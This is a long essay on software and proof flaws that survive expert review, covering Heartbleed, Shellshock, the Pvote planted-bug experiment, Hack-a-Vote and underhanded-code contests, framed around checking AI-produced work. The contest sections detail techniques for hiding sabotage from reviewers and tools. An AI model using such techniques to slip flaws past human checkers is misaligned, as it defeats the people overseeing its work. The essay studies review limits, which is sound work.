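# Flaws that persist however long people check: evidence from planted bugs, published proofs and software

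## What it means for a flaw to survive unlimited checking

Software engineers, mathematicians and scientists rely on colleagues, referees and, increasingly, programs to find the errors they have missed, but all of these checks let some errors through. People usually respond to a missed error by asking for more checking of the same sort. Often the error was visible and nobody had looked for long enough. But some flaws have survived years of expert attention, and for a few of them it is doubtful that more years would have helped.

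At the end of 2011 a German programmer, Robin Seggelmann, contributed a new feature to OpenSSL, the free software that provided encryption for about two-thirds of the web's servers. The feature read a length from an incoming message without checking that it was correct. A stranger could send an almost empty message, declare it to be 64 kilobytes long, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. Seggelmann overlooked the missing check, and so did the reviewer, Stephen Henson, a member of the project's core team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German engineer who created ‘Heartbleed’ bug says it was an accident* (2014). The flaw, now known as Heartbleed, did not become public until April 2014.

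Perhaps Henson read quickly and would have found the problem with another hour. Or perhaps Henson had a way of reading such code that took the length for granted, and would still have done so on the hundredth reading. The miss alone is not evidence for either explanation, because we would expect it under both.

### Terms

An evaluator is a person, team, program or AI model that checks a piece of work. A reviewer-hour is one hour that one person spends looking for flaws. The detection rate is the chance that an evaluator finds a particular flaw in one reviewer-hour, given that it hasn't been found already. Suppose Henson's detection rate for the missing check was one in a thousand (an invented figure). A two-hour review would nearly always miss it, and 5,000 hours, or a little under three years of full-time work, would nearly always catch it, provided the rate held steady, which it might not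 if the reviewer got bored. If the rate was zero, no number of hours would have been enough.

A ceiling is the share of flaws that a given evaluator, using a given method, would never find, however long they searched. Henson might have had a different ceiling with a testing tool than with a printout. One likely cause of a ceiling is a blind spot, a kind of flaw that an evaluator tends to miss because of an assumption or habit. People with the same training often share blind spots, and when they do, a second reader is not much more likely to find what the first one missed.

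Whether something counts as a flaw depends on the specification, the statement of what a program, protocol or proof is supposed to achieve and under what assumptions. In the case of Heartbleed, it was clear that a server should not reveal its memory to strangers. In other cases the specification itself is wrong, and an evaluator can check the work against it line by line indefinitely without finding a discrepancy.

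Flaws also differ in origin. A planted flaw is one that somebody inserts on purpose, for an experiment, a contest or an attack. Heartbleed was accidental, and Seggelmann gave his interview partly to quash rumours that he had built a back door for intelligence agencies. The distinction is an old one in computer security. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documented 50 real flaws. According to *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, its scheme first divides flaws into intentional and inadvertent. The "intentional" class is wider than "planted" because it includes design features that looked harmless but turned out to have bad consequences.

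Planted flaws are especially useful as evidence because the person who planted them knows how many there are. If an experimenter hides five bugs and reviewers find two, the experimenter knows they missed three. With accidental flaws the total is unknown, so the share that reviewers found can only be guessed. But whoever plants a flaw may have designed it to get past reviewers, so the results may not carry over to honest mistakes.

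### Years, hours and unlimited time

"Time" has at least three meanings in arguments about checking, and much confusion comes from switching between them. It can mean the years during which anyone could have looked (exposure), the hours reviewers spend deliberately looking (directed search), or the unlimited time of a thought experiment in which a reviewer never tires or has to stop.

A program can be in use for a long time while almost nobody searches it for flaws. Bash is a program that interprets typed commands on Linux, Mac and many other systems. On 5 August 1989 its first developer, Brian Fox, added a feature that let one running copy of bash pass small pieces of program to another through environment variables, which are named pieces of text that programs pass to each other. The feature also made bash execute any commands that followed such a piece of program, and on many web servers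 a stranger could supply those commands. Stéphane Chazelas reported the flaw, soon nicknamed Shellshock, on 12 September 2014. In *Shellshock*, Wheeler (2014) traced both dates, which are 25 years apart, from primary records.

Over those years, bash spread to more than 70 percent of the machines that connect to the internet, according to *Security Experts Expect ‘Shellshock’ Software Bug in Bash to Be Significant* (Perlroth, 2014). Fox was proud of its "impressive ratio of usage to bugs found". But using bash does not add to the time spent reviewing its code. The Deccan Herald reported that Chet Ramey had maintained the program alone for 22 years as an unpaid hobby. Wheeler quotes the security researcher Michal Zalewski, who thought most people would not have considered auditing bash a sensible use of their time or money.

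When people did look, they found flaws quickly. Chazelas found this one in a single morning, while thinking about a related flaw he had reported earlier. About seven hours after the public announcement, Tavis Ormandy of Google posted a bug that bypassed the official fix. Zalewski soon found two more by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures.

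Shellshock probably survived mostly because people spent too little time checking bash, but a blind spot may also have contributed. The people who found the later bugs had just learned where to look, and in Wheeler's view the hard part had been realising that bash was treating arbitrary environment variables as possible code. Security specialists expected an attacker who controlled *all* of those variables to have won already. An auditor in 2005 might have read the faulty line, among more than 100,000 others, and felt no alarm. The blind spot may therefore have both kept people away from bash and made the flaw look harmless to anyone who did check it.

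OpenSSL was in a similar position. The Register (2014) put the code at 429,699 lines and said that perhaps only Seggelmann and Henson had studied the faulty part before other developers adopted it. The project had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation told Communications of the ACM that publishing code does not help if nobody has the time or inclination to read it. People can also be less inclined to read code because it is old. After an AI model found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, Niels Provos, who had written the code, doubted that any human had looked at it recently. He said in the Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* that most hackers would have assumed others had already examined it.

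Software flaws commonly survive for years. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 security flaws in 11 open projects. The average was about four years overall and roughly seven for OpenSSL, so Heartbleed, which lasted a little over two years, was shorter-lived than average. However, these averages measure calendar time, not time spent checking, and they cover only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed. A flaw that no current evaluator could find, however long they checked, would not be in the data. Alexopoulos and colleagues also note, citing earlier research, that discoveries in a program may tail off because people have stopped searching, not because the flaws have run out.

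The best figures for how long people normally spend checking code come from Google. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about nine million changes there. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and, in a separate five-week sample, spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, or roughly 40 minutes a change. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the order of magnitude should be right. Reviewers don't spend all of that time looking for errors. The employee who introduced review at Google wanted above all to make code understandable to later engineers, and of 44 developers who answered a survey about a recent change, only two said that the comments had found a bug.

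A theorem can be in print for 20 years after only a few days of checking. For scientific papers, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, assumed that each accepted article receives three reviews of six hours each. That is 18 hours in total, or perhaps 30 if referees at another journal had rejected the paper first. The six-hour figure is based on reviewers' own reports, and Aczel and colleagues suspect that people overstate how long they work. Later readers do not necessarily add much checking. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, in a remark included in the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's list of writings on faulty proofs, said that mathematicians hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they already accept.

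In the opposite kind of case, a flaw outlasts real search. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a critical flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind the start-up software of most servers. The faulty code dated from April 2008. According to *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026), maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Two AI systems, one at Anthropic and one at Google, then found the flaw independently. The 18 years would mean little if nobody had checked the code. Because people did, it is reasonable to ask whether they would ever have found the flaw, but we can't tell without knowing how many hours they spent looking.

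A flaw survives unlimited checking, and so lies beyond a reviewer's ceiling, if the reviewer would still miss it with no fatigue and no deadline but the same knowledge and way of reading. If the reviewer's knowledge and method could change, nearly every limit would vanish, and the thought experiment would have little bearing on actual reviewers. A mathematician with a thousand years to spare could learn new fields, write software and come back to the proof as, in effect, a different evaluator. A programmer with enough time could try every possible input to a small program by hand.

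### How strong a claim

When someone says that a flaw was impossible to find, they may be making any of three claims.

The boldest claim is that no evaluator could find the flaw. Taken literally, this is false of nearly every case we can discuss, since flaws get into the record because someone found them. The claim is plausible only if it means that no evaluator could find the flaw *from the material in front of them*. If the fault lies outside that material, even the most skilled reader can't find it by reading more carefully.

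A more modest claim is that a particular kind of evaluator could not find the flaw. Human readers might all miss a flaw that a simple tool reports in a second, and a tool might be unable to detect an error that is obvious to someone who knows what the program is for. It is hard to establish that there is such a ceiling on what an evaluator can find, because a very low detection rate would also produce a long run of failures.

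The weakest claim is that this evaluator would need an impractically long time to find the flaw. The evaluator could eventually find it, but the budget runs out first. For someone who depends on the result on release day, this can feel the same as a ceiling, where the evaluator would never find the flaw. More hours or more evaluators of the same kind help with a slow search, but they are wasted against a ceiling, which calls for a different evaluator or method.

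When AI systems produce research that people must check, it becomes urgent to know whether its flaws are merely slow to find or whether human readers would never notice some of them, however long they looked. Aczel and colleagues estimated that peer review took more than 130 million hours worldwide in 2020, for work written at human speed. AI systems can write papers, proofs and programs without adding to the number of reviewers, so reviewer-hours per result will tend to fall unless something else changes. If the flaws are only slow to find, hiring, training and patience are a reasonable response. If readers would never notice some of them, a laboratory could pay for a very thorough review and still place unjustified confidence in the work.

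### Five questions for each case

Five questions help to tell these situations apart.

1. How many reviewer-hours did the work receive? Years in public are no substitute for this number. Where nobody recorded it, as with most old software, claims about a ceiling start out weak.

2. Did the reviewers know that a flaw was there? A person who knows keeps going after the first clean reading. A person who doesn't will usually stop once the work looks right, and Henson, going through an ordinary contribution from a colleague with a good record of fixing bugs, had no particular reason to go on.

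3. What exposed the flaw? It might have been another reader of the same kind, a tool, an attack, a failure in use, or an insider's confession. If a similar reader found it by similar reading, then that kind of evaluator had no ceiling there, whatever the earlier failures suggested.

4. Would more of the same checking have exposed it? This is a question about something that did not happen, so the answer is always partly a judgement. The best evidence comes from reviewers who carried on well past the usual stopping point, and from what they were finding, if anything, by the end.

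5. What kind of limit, if any, does the case show? It may be a flaw absent from the material, a ceiling for one kind of evaluator, or a search too slow to finish. It may also be no limit at all. Shellshock, for all its 25 years, belongs mostly with the flaws that hardly anyone had tried to find.

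## The Pvote review: three planted bugs in 100 lines of voting software

Nobody recorded how many hours people spent reading bash or OpenSSL, and those readers had little reason to think anything was wrong. In 2007 Ka-Ping Yee, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Wagner, one of Yee's thesis advisers, avoided both problems by planting three bugs in a short voting program, graded easy, medium and hard, and asking expert reviewers to find them. None of the reviewers found the hard bug, and Yee's dissertation records the hours they spent looking.

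### A program written to be reviewed

Pvote was Yee's attempt to make voting machines easier to check. Commercial machines ran on a lot of code. One of them, the Diebold AccuVote TS, had more than 31,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, by Yee's count in *Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features*. Some legislators wanted to make manufacturers publish such code, but Yee thought that would not be enough, because someone would also have to read it, which is slow. Yee was particularly worried about dishonest developers planting bugs. Such bugs are hard to detect even in a careful audit.

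Pvote has only 460 lines of Python, partly because it doesn't draw the ballot. Designers prepare every screen image and sound clip in advance and store them in a file, along with instructions for moving between screens. The program shows what the file specifies, responds to the voter's touches and key presses, and records the choices. Yee usually chose the design that needed the simpler program, even if it had disadvantages elsewhere. The images are uncompressed, for example, because decompression code would also need to be reviewed, and storage is cheaper than a security review.

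Pvote is therefore close to a best case for a reviewer. If experts miss a bug in it, we can't blame the program's size or careless coding.

### What the reviewers had to go on

*RSA is dead* (Wagner, 2013), a message to a cryptography mailing list, describes the bug hunt, which was one part of a wider review of Pvote. Yee and Wagner told the reviewers that the modified program contained at least one bug in a marked region of 100 lines, in the file that handles a voter's progress through the ballot. The reviewers had tools, an outline of the design principles, and an "assurance document" that argued in detail that Pvote was secure and free of bugs. They could also ask the authors questions during the review.

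The reviewers' questions posed a problem because the experiment was meant to imitate an insider attack. Yee warned the reviewers to treat the authors as adversaries who might not always tell the truth. But if the reviewers could believe nothing they were told, they would have spent their limited time looking up trivia. So the authors promised to answer truthfully any factual question that the reviewers could conceivably check mechanically or from an independent source, such as how Python behaves or what the program does when it runs. The promise did not cover questions about why a line of code was there.

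Yee and Wagner looked for bugs to plant that would survive "logic and accuracy testing", a common check in which election officials cast some ballots in advance, typically with at least one vote for each candidate, and see whether the machine tallies them correctly. Many faults would pass this check. Suppose a program lost a selection only when the voter had changed it twice and then gone back a page. Officials who filled in their test ballots from start to finish would never trigger the fault. Someone reading the code could easily miss it too, because each line might look reasonable unless the reader considered the many different things a voter could have done before the program reached it.

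Yee had written Pvote to be as secure and as easy to verify as possible, and he and Wagner added the bugs only afterwards. Entrants in contests for hiding flaws can design a whole program around the flaw. A dishonest developer who planned the bugs from the start might well have hidden them better.

### Twenty hours, or thirty-three

Besides missing the hard bug, the reviewers found few bugs overall. Frantz (2013), in *how reliably do audits spot backdoors?*, called this result "quite scary". Frantz knew some of the reviewers and rated them very good at finding obscure bugs, including timing errors and overflows (where a number is too large for the space set aside for it).

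Yee's dissertation gives two figures for the time the reviewers spent. Chapter 8 gives a total of about 20 reviewer-hours, while appendix E gives about 20 on the first day and 13 on the second, or about 33 in total. Chapter 8 may count only the first day, but that is a guess.

Either figure is generous for 100 lines, since the lower one allows 12 minutes a line and the higher one nearly 20. Reviewers at Google spend about 40 minutes on a 24-line change, or less than two minutes a line, by the rough calculation in the previous section. One programmer's rule of thumb is that an hour is normally enough to check 100 lines of clear code with the author there to answer questions. The lower figure for the Pvote review is 20 times that.

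However, the 20 hours were divided among several people reviewing the same 100 lines, so no one person studied them for that long. If the reviewers shared a blind spot, the second and third would have been less likely to catch what the first missed. Each reviewer also had to learn how the rest of Pvote worked before the marked region made sense, which presumably took some of the time.

### Tiredness, familiarity and trust

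The reviewers reported that they got tired, grew more confident in the code as it became familiar, and tended to trust an author who was friendly to them.

Of these, tiredness matters least here, because a tired reviewer can rest. A laboratory that wants 200 good hours of review can spread them over a month, and the thought experiment in the previous section already assumed a reviewer who never tires.

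Familiarity is more troublesome, because it comes from the checking itself. Somebody reading a line for the tenth time may be remembering what they decided it did on the second reading. They feel that they understand it better, and usually they do, but the feeling also grows when their first interpretation was wrong. If so, the thirtieth hour of checking is less useful than the third, even for a rested reader. Giving the same person unlimited time would not fix this and might make it worse. A reader who had never seen the code would at least start without the mistaken memory.

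Some reviewers found themselves trusting the authors despite an explicit warning that the authors might deceive them. Reviewers in ordinary work, such as Henson with the Heartbleed code, get no such warning. Keeping authors and reviewers apart might prevent this, but reviewers would then have to work out for themselves what a short conversation could have told them. Conversation also has a subtler drawback, because an author who explains a program passes on a way of looking at it, including which parts are routine. The assurance document might have had the same effect, since it gave reviewers reasons to think the program was correct.

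This evidence comes from what a few people said about one exercise. People sometimes misjudge why they missed something, and a reviewer who has just failed to find a bug may be more willing to mention tiredness than a gap in their knowledge. Still, the remarks give some reason to doubt that the detection rate stayed constant throughout the review.

### Students against students: Hack-a-Vote

An earlier exercise at Rice University, published in 2004, had a more encouraging result. Dan Wallach and colleagues had written a demonstration voting machine called Hack-a-Vote in about 2,000 lines of clean, well-commented Java, and they gave it to a graduate computer security class. About a dozen students worked in pairs. Each pair spent two weeks playing corrupt developers and hiding attacks in the program, then had one week to audit the altered programs of two other pairs.

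The auditors weren't allowed to compare the code with the original, which would have exposed every change in seconds. They relied on memory instead, which was a real advantage because they had just spent two weeks studying the same program. According to *Hack-a-vote* (2008), Wallach was still assigning students to rig a voting machine in October 2008.

Two groups audited each program. All but one of the planted hacks were found by at least one group, and about two in three were found by both.

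Some of the hacks left traces that a suspicious reader could follow up. Voters had to enter a four-digit PIN, and several groups built in secret ways around it. One trick was to accept as a PIN a number that already appeared in the code for another reason, such as 1776, which identified a network connection. Other groups tried to evade tests. One rigged the count only on terminals numbered above two, expecting testers to set up no more than two. Another rigged it only after voters had cast a certain number of ballots. Both would fool an election official running a trial, but each needs a condition in the code that has no honest purpose, and an auditor who found it would question it.

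The hack that all four of its auditors missed was less elaborate. It added an option, typed in when someone starts a voting terminal, that disrupted communication with the console that checks PINs. This could put a terminal out of action on election day without altering any votes. Perhaps the auditors were looking mainly for code that stole votes, and start-up options seemed routine.

Auditors noticed another hack but did not correctly work out its effect. Hack-a-Vote counted votes in a table with one entry per candidate. The attackers changed how the program decided whether two candidates were the same person, so that a match on the beginning of a name was enough. If Ann Lee and Ann Leeson (invented names) stood against each other, one would receive both sets of votes and the other would vanish from the result. A mistake in the hack may have confused the auditors. In a class where everyone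 knows that the code contains sabotage, noticing something odd counts as finding a hack, even if nobody can explain it. In a commercial audit, somebody might well ask the developer about it and accept a plausible answer.

The figures are no evidence that the two groups had the same blind spots. Suppose every group had the same chance of finding any given hack, independently of the other group. For both to find two-thirds of the hacks, each would need to find about 82 percent, and both would then miss about 3 percent. The students devised more than a dozen hacks, so it is not surprising that both groups missed one. But with only one such miss, the same figures could also come from a mixture of easy hacks that everyone finds and one that no student would have found.

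The experts did much worse on 100 lines than the students did on 2,000. Nobody recorded how long the students worked, and they had other classes. If each student spent ten hours on the audit that week, which is a guess, each program received 20 reviewer-hours, the same as the lower figure for Pvote. The experts would then have spent at least 20 times as long on each line, yet they still missed a bug.

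The difference is most likely due to the bugs themselves. Wallach's students had two weeks, and most of them probably had little experience of sabotage. Yee knew Pvote better than anyone, and Yee and Wagner set out to make one of the three bugs hard to find. The students' memory of the original program must also have helped them find bugs. Because the rate at which reviewers find planted bugs depends heavily on who planted them, we can't take either result as a general rate.

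### Would more days have found the hard bug?

Bill Cox, the programmer whom Frantz was answering, argued in *how reliably do audits spot backdoors?* (2013) that bugs confined to 100 lines would not have survived a year of open-source review, because people can usually understand that much complexity even when the code is a mess.

Frantz replied that the region was only 100 lines long because the reviewers had so little time. A real system would be many times larger, and an attacker could build a backdoor out of several innocent-looking changes in different places. The search would then get harder faster than the code got longer. If a backdoor needs two lines that are harmless separately, a reviewer has 4,950 pairs to consider in 100 lines and more than 105,000 in Pvote's full 460.

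Frantz's reply is a good argument against relying on audits of large programs, but it doesn't show that Cox was wrong about this bug. The weakness in Cox's claim is that a year measures how long the code is exposed, not how many hours people spend searching it. In a year, a program that few people use would probably get less than the 20 hours of searching that Pvote had already received.

Three days after Cox's message, Wagner invited the mailing list to try, posting a reconstruction of the doctored program with the 100 lines marked. Wagner asked anyone who found the bug to report it privately, to avoid spoiling the exercise for others. If even one volunteer found the hard bug, that would show that people could find it by reading. We could learn much less from failures, because people who gave up had no reason to say so or to record how long they had tried. Wagner also pointed out that the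 conditions were uncontrolled and that volunteers would have a harder time than the original reviewers because nobody would be there to answer their questions.

Frantz's point about size matters a great deal in practice. In 2007 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, led a team of eight, including Yee, that spent under two months reviewing the Sequoia voting system, which had more than 800,000 lines of code. Even if all eight had read code full-time for two months, they would have had about 12 seconds a line between them. Pvote's reviewers did not find the hard bug in 100 lines, and giving the AccuVote's 31,000 lines the same attention would take between 6,000 and 10,000 hours, or roughly three to five years of one person's work.

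The first three of the previous section's five questions have fairly clear answers here. Reviewers spent a total of 20 or 33 hours on the work, depending on which of Yee's figures one uses.

Yee and Wagner had promised the reviewers that there was at least one bug to find, which ought to have helped. In an experiment on code review, a significant number of developers who had missed a common vulnerability could find it once they were explicitly warned that it was there. But after somebody found one bug in Pvote, anyone who kept searching didn't know whether any were left. When only the last bug in a program remains, a warned reviewer may therefore be in much the same position as an unwarned one.

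No reader or tool exposed the hard bug during the review. Yee and Wagner, who had planted it, revealed it themselves. Real attackers would have kept quiet, and the review would have ended with a bug still in the program and some very capable people more confident than before.

The fourth question, whether more of the same checking would have worked, is a matter of judgement. The reviewers stopped after two days because their time was up, so we don't know what they would have found on a third. The result is consistent with a fairly respectable detection rate. If each hour of searching had a 3 percent chance of finding a bug, the bug would still escape 33 hours of searching more than a third of the time, and another hundred hours would find it about 19 times in 20. On that assumption, Cox was right and the reviewers only needed about another week at the same pace.

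But the reviewers' remarks suggest that the rate was falling. If it started at 3 percent and fell by a tenth of its value every hour, as the reviewers grew more confident and paid less attention, they would have about a 74 percent chance of never finding the bug, however long they continued. These numbers are made up, and a real decline would probably level off. But the example shows that a reviewer could search forever and still miss a bug that was well within their ability to find.

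On the fifth question, the experiment shows that the search was too slow for two days of expert time, but it doesn't establish a limit on what expert readers can find. I suspect somebody would eventually have found the hard bug, since 100 lines is so little code and a determined reviewer could have changed method, for instance by writing their own version of the region from the design documents and comparing how the two behaved. I'm less sure the same reviewers would have found it by carrying on as they were.

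## Underhanded-code contests and what simple tools caught

Pvote was a single program with three planted bugs. Since 2004, programmers have produced a much larger collection by competing to write underhanded code, which looks correct to a reader but does something wrong. A researcher later worked out how many entries in one of these contests a few simple tools and rules would catch.

### Contests in looking innocent

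Daniel Horn set up the first contest during the American presidential election of 2004. *The Obfuscated V contest* (Horn, 2004) asked for a program that seemed to count votes properly but favoured a candidate, either always or only on election day. The organisers would run the election-day programs on 1 November, when they had to count correctly. On 2 November judges would read all the entries and run those in each category one at a time, starting with the one that looked most correct. The first to miscount would win its category.

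Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, entered Horn's contest and founded the Underhanded C Contest a year later. According to the new contest's *FAQ*, Craver was impressed that even a very short program could fail on one particular day and so get through testing. The new contest ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. Each time, entrants had to write a program that did a different task, such as blacking out parts of an image or routing airline luggage, while hiding some specified misbehaviour.

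Craver gave more points for short, readable programs, since a long one has more places to hide things. *Weak Crypto Contest* quotes the 2007 rules: "You can hide a semi truck in 300 lines of C." A flaw also earned more if it would pass for an honest mistake once found, and if it still looked harmless in an editor that colours parts of the code. By 2015 entrants had to explain their trick in a separate file, so that the judges could first read the program without knowing the flaw.

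Other contests followed. One for cryptography ran from 2014 to 2018, according to *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Another, in 2017, was for Solidity, a language for programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum blockchain.

### What readers got wrong

Some entries rely on the reader misreading the code. In Horn's contest, seven of the 40 entries that Wheeler could use confused the letter l with the digit 1, or the letter O with zero. The winning program in the luggage contest, described in the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009), was missing a comma in a list of swear words and their polite replacements, so a check-in clerk who typed "damn" in the comment field deleted the record for that bag. Readers miss the error because the list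 looks tidy and they assume the comma is there. One runner-up surrounded a wrong character with needless repetition, so that the reader would follow the pattern instead of checking each item.

Comments, the notes programmers leave in code, can also mislead. Peter Jaric, announcing the winner of a 2015 JavaScript contest, admitted that he found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. Wheeler describes a Python program that uses a symbol which starts a comment in several other languages but not in Python. Somebody who knew only Python would be less likely to mistake the code after it for a comment, but most professionals know several languages. Wheeler didn't notice the trick even in an editor that coloured live code differently from comments.

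Readers also tend to relax when they see a safety check. Craver awarded extra points for spite, and several entrants put their flaws in code for validation or error-checking. One entry in the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2013 Challenge* (2013) had a visible check that the compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, was allowed to delete. The rules of the C language treat the situation the check guarded against as impossible, although it did arise in practice.

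The 2015 task was to check whether a nuclear warhead awaiting dismantling was real. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, gave first place to Linus Åkesson for a program of about 60 lines. Two of its files used the same name for a type of number that took up eight bytes in one file and four in the other. The program therefore misread its data, so a country could pass off a fake warhead that contained only a little of the right material. Each file was sound when read separately, and Craver found nothing suspicious in the rest of the code.

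A reader could understand every line of John Meacham's winning program in the Underhanded C Contest's *This year's challenge* (2008) and still approve it. The program blacked out parts of an image by changing every digit of a pixel's brightness to zero. A bright pixel, with a three-digit value, became three zeros, and a dark one became a single zero. Both look black on a screen, but anyone who reads the numbers in the file can tell them apart.

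Rereading probably helps with some of these flaws and not others. A tired reader may miss a comma one day and see it the next. But rereading Meacham's 55 lines will do little for someone who assumes that a black pixel carries no information, because they have misunderstood what the program has to achieve.

### What nobody measured

The judges picked winners for their deceptiveness, so the famous entries are weak evidence of how well a typical planted flaw would survive review. The Underhanded C Contest's website doesn't readily provide the losing entries. Wheeler asked for the full set but hadn't received it when the study came out.

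Nobody counted how many reviewers missed a given entry, or recorded how detection grew with time. Entrants also had to beat only a fairly low standard of review. Craver asked for code that could pass "a cursory examination of the source" in *2nd Underhanded C Contest Begins*, and the sponsor of the 2015 contest referred to "informal code review" in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. However, the prizes were small (originally a case of beer, according to the Underhanded C Contest's *About* page), and an attacker with real money at stake might work harder than the entrants did.

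A few anecdotes describe how the judges fared. The 2008 contest had more than 100 entries, and the organisers did not find it easy to work out what they all did. Craver (2015), in *2014 Winners*, recalled staring at one very short and readable entry without finding the bug, which was in a function that the entrant had left out of the file and mentioned only in a comment. Studying the rest of the code would not have revealed it, although a reader who took the comment seriously might have asked to see the missing function.

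### Explanations that were wrong

Horn's contest is the most useful for research because the organisers published the code of every entry they scored, with a one-line explanation of each trick. Wheeler, who had submitted two of the entries, looked for the exact lines responsible for each trick. In four cases the published explanation was wrong, misleading or described code that wasn't in the entry.

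Two of the four are minor. One explanation used "gets" as programmers' slang for assigning a value, but "gets" is also the name of a C function, which the entry never called. In another entry, the program itself was fine, and the cheating was in a compiler instruction that the organisers hadn't documented.

The other two are more worrying. In Ryan Cumings's entry, the organisers blamed a zero used in place of a letter O. The zero was there, but the main problem was arithmetic elsewhere in the program, which sent every vote to one of only two rows in the results table. Horn's rules told entrants to send nothing with their code except instructions for running it, so the organisers presumably had to find the trick by reading. They found something that looked like a trick, and a reviewer who has done that may be more likely to stop looking than one who has found nothing.

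In the last case, the explanation described a trick that is not in the published program, which seems to count votes correctly. Perhaps the organisers posted the wrong version of the file. Wheeler excluded this entry, leaving 40.

### Five measures and 40 programs

Wheeler then chose five simple measures:

- running the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't;
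- restricting macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands before it interprets the code;
- banning names that a reader could confuse with numbers, such as a lone l;
- colouring the code and automatically reformatting it, so that live code can't hide on the same line as a comment;
- turning on the compiler's optional warnings.

Together, these would catch 30 of the 40 entries. The compiler should have caught one more, which used misleading indentation to disguise what the program was repeating, but its check for such indentation failed, apparently because of a defect that Wheeler reported. Wheeler judged that six of the remaining nine looked odd enough for a human reviewer to question, which left three.

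The judges in 2004 gave the two winners 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10, but the compiler's warnings point to the flaw in both. The three programs that got past everything scored only 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7. One of them checked twice for a lowercase n when it should also have checked for a capital N, so it counted every valid vote for Ralph Nader as "other". A single test vote would have exposed this. All three programs miscount on any day, and Wheeler notes that good tests would expose every program of that kind. The flaws that readers miss are often different from the ones that tools miss, so changing method can quickly reveal a flaw that further reading might not.

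The figure of 30 is less certain than it looks, though, because half of it rests on judgements about what a tool or rule would do. Compiler warnings were the only check Wheeler ran on every program, and they account for the other 15 in the study's table. He also used a much newer compiler than Horn's rules allowed, so a reviewer in 2004 would have had less help from compiler warnings.

Wheeler also chose the measures after seeing the entries, so 75 percent is not an estimate of what they would catch in unfamiliar programs. Wheeler acknowledges choosing them this way and answers, fairly, that the aim was only to show that simple, general measures can often detect underhanded code. Wheeler also did not test the measures on honest programs. Many of the entries triggered warnings about ordinary mistakes unrelated to the trick, and a reviewer of a large program might have to go through thousands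 of those.

Still, some of the success may carry over, because people who write underhanded code keep using the same tricks. Five familiar types of error account for 25 of the 40 entries in Horn's contest. About a third of the entries to the 2015 contest exploited how computers handle the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. In 2007 David Wagner, of the Pvote bug hunt, submitted the same flaw as another contestant. Many of the tricks are also mistakes programmers make by accident, and compiler writers had been adding warnings about those for years.

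### Entrants who expected the tools

An attacker can run the compiler too, and fix anything it warns about before anyone else sees the code. All the winning and runner-up programs in the Underhanded C Contest's *This year's challenge* (2007) got past compiler warnings. So did a joint winner described in the contest's *The 2005 challenge* (2005), a small image-blurring program by Natori Shin. It left the corners of a table of numbers unfilled, so they kept leftover data about the image file, such as its owner, which subtly affected the blurred picture. The organisers thought automatic analysis could not easily flag the flaw.

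Wheeler recommends keeping some countermeasures secret for this reason. Attackers would then have to write code that does one particular wrong thing, looks right to a person and passes checks they can't try out in advance.

Cryptography was the main exception. Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest exploited highly technical weaknesses in the cryptography itself, whereas the five measures target misleading uses of a programming language. Wheeler didn't examine these entries in detail but concluded that specialists must review such code in depth. Wagner's 2007 entry illustrates the problem. It used a well-known trick for swapping two values, which in one situation set them to zero instead. The cipher's internal table slowly filled with zeros until messages went through unencrypted. A C programmer might spot the faulty swap, but it takes some knowledge of the cipher to see how much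 damage it does.

Solidity's developers responded to their contest by changing the tools and the language. Christian Reitwiessner, whose account Wheeler quotes, wrote that many entries gave a new meaning to a name that Solidity already used, such as the one for the current time. The compiler had begun to warn about some cases of this shortly before the contest, so the warnings were not all due to it, and the developers were still extending them afterwards. They also found that a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, could detect some of the attacks automatically. Another common trick was to send money to a program without triggering the code that would record it, which Reitwiessner thought was hard to prevent through the language.

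A compiler warning helps everyone who later reviews code in that language without adding to review time, whereas the Pvote reviewers' effort went into one program.

### More reading or another method

None of the contests has a figure for reviewer-hours, and Wheeler doesn't give one for the study. The judges knew that each program was supposed to contain a flaw, but the organisers of Horn's contest still misidentified one flaw and described another that wasn't in the file. Wheeler found both errors by reading more closely, so they aren't evidence of a limit on what human readers can find.

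More reading would probably have uncovered most of these flaws. With the organisers' hints, Wheeler traced nearly all of them to particular lines, and the work became easier over time. The study notes that the entries were sorted from hardest to easiest, which may explain some of the improvement. But Wheeler suspected that practice also mattered, and that training on examples could make reviewers much better at finding such flaws. The Pvote reviewers, by contrast, had reported tiredness and overconfidence. If both impressions are right, a stuck reviewer might gain more from a day studying other people's underhanded code than from a day rereading the same program.

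The contests are too selective to show a limit on what human reviewers can find, but Wheeler's results do show one for a compiler. A compiler gives the same warnings every time it runs on the same program with the same settings. The one Wheeler used gave no direct warning of the flaw in 25 of the 40 programs, and rerunning it would not change that. After one run, it is obvious that finding more of the flaws requires a different check, but human reviewers get no such signal.

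## Two proofs that expert reading could not settle: Kapranov and Voevodsky, and the Kepler conjecture

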